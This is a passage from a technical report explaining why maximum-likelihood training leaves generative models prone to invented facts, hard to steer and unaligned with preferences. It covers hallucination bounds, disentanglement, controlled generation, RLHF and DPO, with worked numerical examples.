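| Lower bound on errors | 0.197 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Actual error rate | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Extra loss on new data (nats) | 0 | 0.044 | infinite |

All three models reject the 200 unseen birthdays in the test, so err_iiv is 0.1 for each. The model that never guesses generates no errors, but it gives zero probability to a fifth of the true statements.

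Likelihood training pushes δ towards zero for a simple reason. Multiply the probability of every accepted output by a factor s and rescale so that the total is 1. The loss changes by

−p(A) log s + log(1 − q(A) + s·q(A))

and its derivative at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. The model with half as many guesses has q(A) = 0.9 and p(A) = 0.8, so reducing s improves its likelihood and brings the missing guesses back. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ. This is a weak requirement, which even a model that gives every plausible output the same probability would meet.

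In this account, invented facts come from an imperfect fit to finite data, since a model that matched the distribution p exactly would make no errors. The derivation doesn't depend on generating text one token at a time, so this cause of error is separate from the drift in long texts.

### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound requires knowing how much of the data distribution the training set has missed. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in the training set. If we remove a statement at random, its fact is absent from the remaining statements only if it appeared once. The share of statements whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will contain an unseen fact.

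Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive the first bound of this kind, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". They assume arbitrary facts, for which no pattern in the data gives any clue to the right answer. If sr is the share of the N training examples that answer a question no other example answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

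err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% wrong. With δ = 0, the correction terms lower the guaranteed rate to 18.9% for a billion examples and to 7.7% for a million.

The 20% is a share of the statements in the corpus, so a thousand mentions of Einstein's birthday count as a thousand statements. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often it occurs. A model could be almost always right about famous people and almost always wrong about obscure ones, and still have an error rate of 20%.

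Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate is at most about sr, so no proof can guarantee a much higher error rate for every calibrated model in this setting.

The argument does not apply to many facts. Kalai and Vempala contrast posts about who had what for lunch, half of which might appear only once, with the titles of academic articles, which usually appear in several bibliographies and indexes. They see no statistical reason for a base model to invent article titles or to make mistakes in sums, which follow rules. Language models have nevertheless invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

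The first bound also covers models that are too weak for a task, since their err_iiv stays high however much data they are trained on. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options, it errs at least half the time. In ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

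### Experiments with deliberate miscalibration

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the predicted relationship by varying how often each fact appears in training. The simplest models in the paper predicted each word from the one before it and learned from 10,000 statements, each listing two actors, a film and its director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so an error rate well below the share of once-seen facts doesn't contradict the bound.

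Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies, each with seven attributes such as birth date and employer. In one run with T5-small, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Two thirds of the way through training, they began to repeat 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Its error rate when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, but would have kept falling slowly without the repetition.

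The method did not carry over to GPT-2. In both GPT-2 models tested, repeating examples at the end of training increased the rate of false statements, while repeating them at the start lowered it by 8 to 10%. This is compatible with the theory, because miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't ensure that a model gets any closer to it. The GPT-2 result is probably more relevant to current chat systems, most of which share GPT-2's decoder-only design.

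Repetition may make a model's output less varied, since the model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Still, the experiments suggest a possible drawback to removing duplicate texts from a corpus. Developers do this partly to prevent overfitting and the copying that comes with it, but it may encourage invention because it can leave more facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns suggest repeating only those once-seen facts, which they had not yet tried.

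### Falsehoods already in the corpus

All of these bounds assume that the training data are true. Real corpora contain many errors, and a model that fits a corpus closely reproduces them, as with Sydney in the earlier example. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such errors imitative falsehoods and published the benchmark TruthfulQA in 2022 to measure how language models mimic human misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues report that training after the base model stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The ten popular benchmarks whose grading they reviewed in 2025 do not include TruthfulQA, which now seems mainly of historical importance.

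More data can reduce invented falsehoods while increasing imitated ones. A model is less likely to invent a birthday that appears on more pages, but it will repeat a misconception more often if more pages contain it. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time it was asked, so a user who repeated the question would have noticed a problem. When most of a corpus repeats a misconception, the model will usually give the same false answer, and comparing several answers won't expose it.

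### Whether a model has to invent

A system that never invents anything is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It doesn't contradict the bound, because it is badly calibrated as a model of text.

A base model can also reply "I don't know", but maximum likelihood trains it to do so as often as people do in similar texts. People who don't know a birthday seldom write about it. When they do admit ignorance, they are describing gaps in their own knowledge, which may have little to do with the gaps in the training set. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct abstains on an unseen question at the same rate as in the data, and otherwise guesses.

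The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. Both papers reprint an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, but afterwards the match was worse. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, in which reducing inventions makes a model less calibrated. But the chart is only indirect support, because multiple-choice questions test a different kind of calibration from the one in the proof.

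If later training can remove inventions, their persistence needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns nothing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

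c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c > t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses a whole point.

The calculation makes a good case that current benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from grading. Measuring that would take an experiment with otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules. Models with access to a search engine invent less but still have an incentive to guess, because a guess scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

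### Validity against breadth

A model could also avoid errors by keeping to a small set of safe outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this choice as a game without probabilities. An opponent picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent then reveals its strings one by one, eventually showing all of them. After each string, the generator must produce a new one from the same language, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded. They prove that some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes for every list of candidates, even an infinite one. But the algorithm may end up producing only a narrow part of the language.

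A version of their game with integers shows why breadth is harder. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. A generator that always names a number larger than any it has seen never makes a mistake, but it may never produce a negative number. Another generator might try to settle on exactly the right set. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator settles on the integers from 0 upwards, which it must eventually do because that could be the right set. Then the opponent reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator settles on the integers from −1 upwards. If the opponent repeats this forever with −2, −3 and so on, it reveals every integer. The right set is then all the integers, but the generator never settles on it for good because it keeps returning to smaller sets.

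Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a similar result for random training examples. If no algorithm can work out which candidate is the right one, as in the game with integers, then no generator that writes token by token can become both valid and complete as the data grow. A generator can achieve validity alone, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with the number of examples. They also show that, for generators whose range of outputs eventually stops changing, achieving both remains impossible even if completeness allows any finite number of omissions.

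The definitions of breadth and validity match the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The forward divergence is infinite if breadth is incomplete, and the reverse is infinite if the model can produce any invalid output. Because these definitions are all-or-nothing, the theorem implies less about real language models. Most of them give every string a positive probability, so they have full breadth but don't count as valid, whether they err once in ten texts or once in a billion.

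*Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures partial success by defining breadth as the fraction of the language's first N strings that the generator ever produces, as N grows. By this measure, the original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan has zero breadth on some languages. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that a better algorithm achieves a breadth of at least one half on every language while remaining valid, and that no higher fraction is possible in general. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also allows a fixed rate of errors. For every combination of error rate and breadth, it finds a list of candidates on which an algorithm can achieve that combination and nothing stricter. When a higher error rate allows more breadth is still an open question.

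Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. In the game with integers, suppose the opponent also reveals numbers outside the set and marks them as invalid. The generator can then assume that the answer is all the integers until it sees an invalid number. If −4 is invalid and −3 is valid, the set must start at −3. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with such examples a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every list of candidates, and see this as an argument for human feedback after pretraining. Ordinary maximum likelihood can't use a text marked as invalid, because its loss contains only the probabilities of texts to imitate.

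## Why likelihood does not give control over the output

A generator could produce only true, varied and well-formed outputs and still give its user no way to choose among them. The user has control when changing a setting, such as a slider for the age of a face, a class label or a written instruction, has a predictable effect on the output. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions that work on controlled generation usually makes without checking: that some value of the setting produces the wanted output, that this holds from any starting point, and that the output follows directly from the setting.

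A probability distribution over outputs does not let a user choose what kind of output to sample. Someone who wants a portrait of a bearded man can only keep sampling until one appears, which takes about 1,000 samples on average if such portraits make up 0.1% of the distribution. More convenient control has to come from the model's latent variables or from a condition that the model receives with each training example.

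### Latent variables as sliders

The two portrait programs in the first section had equal likelihoods because their sliders differed only by a rotation. In general, if a model turns independent bell-curve noise z into an output g(z), then the model that outputs g(Rz) has the same likelihood for any rotation R. This is because the density of z depends only on the length of z, which R does not change.

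In an example from *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018), three latent variables control the angle of a face, the brightness of its skin and the length of its hair. After one rotation of these variables, raising the first by one unit turns the face by 0.75 units, brightens the skin by 0.25 and lengthens the hair by 0.61. To lengthen the hair by one unit and change nothing else, a user has to move the three variables together, by 0.61, −0.61 and 0.50.

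Researchers call latent variables disentangled if each one controls a single factor of this kind. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond bell curves to any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density. Infinitely many invertible functions f leave the variables' joint distribution unchanged but make every component of f(z) depend on every component of z. If the sliders are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, one can convert each to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back.

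For every model in which each latent variable controls one feature of the output, there is therefore another that produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, but in which each latent variable affects every feature. A method trained only on outputs cannot determine which of the two models produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this remains true with infinite data. However, the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and real images may have structure that leads training to the first kind of model.

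Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They used six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and trained each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

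Some of the runs produced well-disentangled models, but these were hard to find without labels because neither the likelihood bound nor the reconstruction error reliably identified them. Settings chosen for a high disentanglement score did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 80.7% of trials on the same images and the same measure. When the images and the measure were chosen at random, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance.

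### Side information and architecture

An additional observed variable can remove the ambiguity. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) let the distribution of the latent variables depend on a variable recorded with each example, such as a class label or the time. The latent variables must be independent of one another for each value of that recorded variable.

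Suppose a collection of portraits has labels for outdoor snapshots and studio pictures, and brightness and smile width are independent within each group. Outdoors, brightness has a variance of 4 and smile width a variance of 1. In the studio, these variances are swapped. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives new variables with a covariance of 1.5 outdoors and −1.5 in the studio, so they are no longer independent within either group. With only one group, a model could rescale the variables to equal variance and then rotate them freely, but no single rescaling works for both groups.

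Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the side information, a model that matches the data has the right latent variables up to simple transformations. Often these only reorder the variables and rescale each one. The training objective is still a bound on the likelihood, now of an image given its label. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee requires in practice: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of the latent variables, infinite data, and training that finds the global optimum.

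Architecture can also favour useful latent variables. Rolínek and colleagues explain why variational autoencoders often disentangle better than the rotation argument suggests. The encoder adds noise to each latent variable independently. Noise in a variable with a strong effect on the image spoils the reconstruction, so training makes that noise small, but the bound includes a penalty that grows as the noise shrinks.

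Suppose a change in the angle of a face alters the pixels ten times as much as a change in hair length. If each factor has its own latent variable, only the first needs very low noise. If the latent variables are rotated by 45 degrees, both strongly affect the pixels and need low noise. When the noise is small, the total penalty for low noise depends on the logarithm of the product of the two effects, which is 10 × 1 = 10 before the rotation and 7.1 × 7.1 = 50.5 after it. The rotation therefore lowers the bound by log 5.05, or about 1.6 nats per image, but leaves the likelihood unchanged.

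This preference is a side effect of a restriction that developers probably introduced to make the computation easier. It disappears if both factors alter the pixels equally, and the directions that alter the pixels most may not be the ones a user cares about. Locatello and colleagues' models all had this kind of encoder, but their scores still depended heavily on the random seed.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) turns this accidental property into an explicit assumption. It proves that latent variables are identifiable without labels if small changes in different variables always move the output in perpendicular directions. The guarantee is useful only where the real factors behave this way, and the data alone can't show whether they do. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examined how cleanly networks that model atoms separate geometry from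 chemical composition. It found that the training task affected this separation more than symmetries built into the network did, which suggests that labels matter more than architecture in this narrow field.

### What a label is worth to the likelihood

Developers more often supply the setting themselves. They train the model on pairs of an output x and a condition c, such as a photograph and its class, and the model learns q(x|c). The best possible loss without the condition is the entropy H(x). With the condition it is H(x|c), the average entropy that remains once c is known. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

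I(x; c) = H(x) − H(x|c) = H(c) − H(c|x) ≤ H(c)

A condition can improve the log-likelihood by at most its own entropy. For a label with 1,000 classes, that is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The reduced Glow model has a loss of 3.46 bits per colour value, or about 7,400 nats for a 32 by 32 colour image, so the label can reduce the loss by less than 0.1%.

Ignoring the label only some of the time lowers the log-likelihood even less. If a model follows the label in half of its samples and otherwise produces an image from a random class, it loses at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many classes there are, yet a user would consider the label broken. Long captions contain more information in total, but a single detail may add very little to the log-likelihood. If cats stand to the left and to the right of dogs equally often, getting the side right can add at most 0.69 nats.

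*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument and tests it with flow models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A conditional model can classify a photograph by finding the label that makes the photograph most probable. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 56.8% and a loss of 3.47 bits per colour value. Adding a classification term to the training objective raised accuracy to 83.2%, but it also raised the loss on the images to 3.54 bits.

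Over 3,072 colour values, that increase is about 150 nats per image. A label with ten possible values can contribute at most 2.3 nats, so maximum likelihood rules out this exchange, though many users would accept it. The conflict presumably comes from limited capacity or imperfect training, since a model that matched the conditional distribution exactly would have the lowest possible loss and classify as well as the data allow. This report therefore counts the effect of the label as lost in the fit.

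A model can learn to use a label even when the label barely improves likelihood. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) describes an autoregressive model that received one of 1,000 ImageNet labels with each image. The likelihood hardly changed, but the samples looked much better, and the classes were clearly distinct. Even a gain of a few nats can be enough for a model to learn a relationship if it is easy to learn and the network has enough capacity. The loss doesn't show whether this has happened, so someone has to change the label and look at the samples. Image generators then usually use guidance to strengthen the effect of the label or caption.

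### Latent variables that do nothing

A variational autoencoder can end up with latent variables that have no effect on its output. Two such models of text can have the same output distribution q but differ in how they use the latent variable z. In the first, z sets the topic, and the decoder generates a text about it. In the second, the decoder is a strong autoregressive model that determines the topic as it generates the text, without using z.

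In the second model, the encoder can return the same distribution π(z) for every text, which makes the divergence term zero and the bound equal to the log-likelihood. In the first model, if z carries 3 nats of information about the topic, the decoder's predictions improve by 3 nats, but the divergence term lowers the bound by the same 3 nats plus any error the encoder makes. Unless the encoder is perfect, the training objective is therefore higher for the second model, whose latent variable has no effect on the text.

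The preference depends on the decoder being able to reach a good likelihood without the latent variables. A weaker decoder, such as one that predicts all pixels independently given z, needs them, but some may still go unused. Rolínek and colleagues describe a typical pattern where the encoder gives some variables high precision and fills the others with pure noise, which the decoder ignores. This may be harmless if the model has more latent variables than it needs, but a user who adjusts an unused one will see no change in the output.

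### Requirements on the whole distribution

Some requirements apply to a collection of outputs rather than to any single output. For example, a publisher might want half of all generated biographies to be about women. A score that rewards each biography of a woman is highest when every biography is about a woman, and a score that ignores gender does not change the proportion.

If the corpus is mostly about men, a perfect copy of it will be too, so the wanted proportion is missing from the data. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from an existing language model a and look for the distribution p that meets the requirement with the smallest divergence KL(p||a). Let φ(x) be 1 if text x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The solution has the form

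p(x) ∝ a(x) × e^(λφ(x))

where λ is the number that makes the average of φ equal to one half. Several requirements give several such terms in the exponent. If the requirement is that every output must have some property, p is simply the original model restricted to outputs that have it.

The starting model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. To reach 50%, each biography of a woman has to become e^λ = 12.5 times more probable relative to the rest, so λ is 2.53. The relative frequencies among the women's biographies stay the same, as do those among the men's. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is only 0.65 nats per biography.

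A reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman, combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model, would have the same optimum. But that reward doesn't specify the target of one half, and the value needed to reach the target depends on the original model. If 20% of the original model's biographies were about women, the reward would have to be 1.39. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows more generally that training on rewards with such a penalty is a special case of matching a target distribution.

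Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ by drawing texts from the original model, weighting each by e^(λφ(x)) and adjusting λ until the weighted average of φ(x) matches the desired value. This defines p but provides no way to draw samples from it, so they train a second language model π to minimise the cross-entropy relative to p. They draw the training texts from a model they can sample and weight each text by the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under that model. They begin by sampling from the original model and switch to the latest version of π whenever it has come closer to p. This last stage is still maximum likelihood training, but it replaces the data distribution with one that has the wanted property.

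The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%. In a second test, the target was 40% scientists, 40% artists, 10% business people and 10% athletes. Scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and artists from about 10% to 32%, while athletes fell from 19.5% to 11.9%. Business people were already near the target. In a test where the target was for every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% were about women.

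These are large changes in the right direction, but most of them stop well short of the target. Part of the reason may be that such a shortfall adds so little to the divergence. A model that produces 36% women where the target has 50%, but otherwise matches the target, has a divergence of only 0.04 nats per biography. The other approaches had worse problems. A model rewarded for the probability of its texts under a target distribution of very positive texts wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples.

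### Control by prompt

Language models usually carry out instructions typed in plain words, which seems to contradict much of this argument. An autoregressive model learns a distribution over continuations for every beginning, so any text can serve as a condition. Ordinary corpora contain many instructions followed by compliance, such as exercises with solutions and questions with answers. Korbak notes that GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training for these tasks.

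The mutual-information argument helps explain this success. A prompt can reduce the loss far more than a class label can, because it affects the prediction of every token that follows. If the title of an article makes each of its 500 tokens easier to predict by 0.2 nats on average, a model that ignores the title has a loss 100 nats higher per article. Likelihood training therefore gives strong control over properties that show throughout a text, such as its language, topic and format. An instruction about one detail, such as whether to end with a question, may again reduce the loss by less than a nat.

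A model trained only on likelihood also follows an instruction no more often than the instruction is followed in its corpus. Suppose the line "Write a poem about the sea" comes before a poem in 60% of cases and before the next exercise on a worksheet in the other 40%. A model that matches these frequencies exactly will write a poem 60% of the time. The user can get a poem more often by starting with text that almost always comes before one, perhaps a title page from an anthology, but has to guess which contexts the corpus contains. According to Korbak, making a model reliably helpful in conversation typically takes further training on example conversations or human feedback.

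Maximum likelihood training also makes it hard to change one property of a text without changing others that usually occur with it. Suppose the difficulty and formality of texts have a correlation of 0.8, and both follow bell curves. Texts that are one standard deviation easier than average are then, on average, 0.8 standard deviations less formal. If a prompt specifies only that the text should be easy to read, a model that perfectly matches the data will also tend to make it less formal, even if the user wanted to change only the difficulty.

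*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured such side effects by asking models to rewrite texts, for example to change their reading difficulty or formality. The side effects were severe in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Some models had a smaller overall error than others in the same family, but the side effects remained. More detailed instructions, numerical scales and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly.

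Developers had trained these models further after pretraining, so the result does not isolate the effect of maximum likelihood. The correlation between properties is one possible explanation, but the further training may also have had side effects. Newer models may do better.

Cheng and colleagues test control more generally, for both language models and image generators. They choose a measurable property, such as the length of a reply or the number of cars in a picture, and divide its range into bins. From a given starting point, they draw prompts at random and record which bins the outputs fall into. With ten bins, 104 samples are enough to be 95% sure of reaching every bin that has a probability of at least 5%. Repeating this from many starting points shows which values a user can reach from all of them.

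They found that models often failed on simple tasks, and they call control "surprisingly fragile". Results varied widely between models, tasks and kinds of output. The test counts a value as unreachable if random prompts seldom produce it, so a skilled user might still find a prompt that works. But if only experts can find such prompts, prompting still gives less control than a setting with a predictable effect.

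Numerical settings are a particularly hard case, because people rarely write a score for humour or helpfulness in front of a text. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) add such numbers to the prompt, for example a weight of 0.8 on one quality and 0.2 on another, and use rewards to train the model to follow them. They report that the balance of rewards follows the weights, including combinations not seen in training, and does so more closely than with an earlier method based on supervised fine-tuning.

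## Why likelihood does not encode preferences

Most requests have many possible answers, and users like some of them much more than others. At best, maximum likelihood training teaches a model to produce good and bad answers as often as they occur in the corpus. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to discuss it, but nobody wants the model to state it as fact in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a programming assistant has to recognise common mistakes without making them as often as the average programmer.

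### Two groups of readers and one corpus

Suppose that in a corpus of replies to medical questions, 60% are short and 40% are detailed. Patients prefer the short replies, and nurses prefer the detailed ones. If one developer serves patients and another serves nurses, but both train on this corpus, a method that uses only the data distribution p gives them the same model, which can't match both groups' preferences. A larger corpus doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of p.

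Frequency may still be evidence of quality, since people often repeat what they like. But this is an assumption about how the corpus was produced, and we can't confirm it from the frequencies alone. Short replies might be common because readers like them or because they are quick to write.

Corpora also contain reviews and complaints in which people state their preferences, so a good language model may well predict that nurses want more detail. Such a model can describe both rankings, but the corpus doesn't determine which one its replies should follow. The developer has to choose, through a prompt, a selection of training texts or judgements of the model's outputs.

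### Errors that cost the same

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to real texts, not on how it divides the rest, so it doesn't measure how harmful the alternatives are. Suppose a leaflet contains the words "take 5 mg", and two models both give these words a probability of 0.9. The first gives the remaining 0.1 to "take 5 milligrams", and the second gives it to "take 50 mg". Both have a loss of 0.105 nats on these words, although only the second model's alternative dose could poison a patient.

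*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why likelihood is a poor objective for writing summaries. It does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It pushes the model to give probability to all human summaries, including badly written ones. And samples can get worse as the model continues from its own text. A model that fit the distribution of human summaries perfectly would avoid the first and third problems, but it would still produce bad summaries as often as they appear in the training data.

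Two early remedies trained systems such as translators with a measure of how bad each error is. Minimum-risk training minimises the average penalty on the model's own outputs. If the synonym has a penalty of 0.1 and the wrong dose a penalty of 1, the first model averages 0.01 and the second 0.1. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood keeps the usual loss but trains on variants of each reference text, drawn with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the variant's score and τ controls how much the variants differ. With scores of 1 for the original wording, 0.9 for the synonym and 0 for the wrong dose, and τ = 0.2, the model would train on the original wording 62% of the time, the synonym 38% and the wrong dose 0.4%.

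Both methods need a reference text and a formula for scoring other texts against it. For summaries, a common formula was ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models. On pairs from their own improved model, agreement was about 50%, no better than chance. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* that some qualities are hard to express as a formula. People can often still say which of two outputs they prefer.

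### From comparisons to a tilted distribution

The usual way to learn from such judgements is to give every output x a reward r(x) and assume that people choose between two outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−[r(x₁) − r(x₂)]))

A difference of 1 in reward means that people prefer the output with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Developers train a network, the reward model, to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. This is still maximum likelihood, but the data now consist of choices between outputs. The choices determine only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the probability of the judgements.

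The next step is to train the language model towards outputs with high rewards. Maximising the average reward alone would put all the probability on the best output, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model q₀:

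J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q||q₀)

Here q₀ is the base model or a supervised fine-tuned version of it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a target distribution

q*(x) = q₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log [q*(x)/q₀(x)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms with log q₀ cancel, and what remains is

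J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q||q*)

Since β log Z doesn't depend on q, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse divergence from q*, so the optimum is q = q*. The formula has the same form as the one Khalifa and colleagues used to raise the share of biographies about women, with r/β in place of λφ. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

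For example, suppose a base model gives mediocre answers 70% of the time, fine ones 25% and excellent ones 5%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e² = 7.39 and e⁴ = 54.6. Dividing the results (0.70, 1.85 and 2.73) by their sum, 5.28, gives new probabilities of 13%, 35% and 52%.

| Penalty β | Mediocre | Fine | Excellent | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
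|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% | 1.91 | 2.54 |

If the base model matched its corpus exactly, tilting it with β = 0.5 would lower the corpus's average log-likelihood by 0.96 nats per answer. Further likelihood training on that corpus would therefore push the model back towards 70% mediocre answers.

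Tilting only reweights answers that the base model can already produce, so an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero. With β = 0.5, an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts needs a reward about 7 points above the rest to become as probable as all the others combined.

### Direct preference optimisation

Drawing samples from q* is hard because Z is a sum over every possible text. The original solution was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both the reward model and the sampling.

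They start from the rearranged formula, r(x) = β log [q*(x)/q₀(x)] + β log Z, and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the unknown log Z cancels. The probability that people prefer x₁ to x₂ becomes

1/(1 + e^(−β[log q*(x₁)/q₀(x₁) − log q*(x₂)/q₀(x₂)]))

Developers replace q* with the model being trained and adjust its parameters to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. In the example with β = 0.5, tilting makes excellent answers 10.3 times as probable as before and fine ones 1.4 times. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2. Multiplying that by β gives the reward difference of 1, so the formula gives the same 73% as the rewards do.

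At the start of training, the model equals q₀, so it gives each text in a pair a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Each update makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they report results at least as good as with reinforcement learning.

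The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It can fall even while the preferred text becomes less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability may then go to texts that nobody has judged.

### The summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues provided early evidence that training on preferences can achieve what maximizing likelihood does not. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. They first fine-tuned language models on these summaries with the ordinary likelihood loss. Then they collected 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and trained the language models against it using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

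Human judges preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries received the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the original summaries.

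With ordinary sampling, a model that matched the data distribution perfectly would score 50%, below the observed 61%, because its summary and the original would be independent draws from the same distribution. The experiment is therefore evidence that the data itself lacked the quality judges wanted, and that the model had not merely failed to learn it.

Length explains part of the gain, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points, which left the larger model at about 65%. Length also explains about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model.

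Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a supervised model's log-probability could measure a summary's quality. Given pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, people preferred the more probable one at most 50% of the time. Larger supervised models did not reliably do better. The reward models' scores matched people's preferences 62% of the time.

### Following instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to the much wider range of requests that people sent to GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers produced the baseline. The reward model learned from the contractors' rankings of 4 to 9 model outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, without any human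 answers, then produced InstructGPT.

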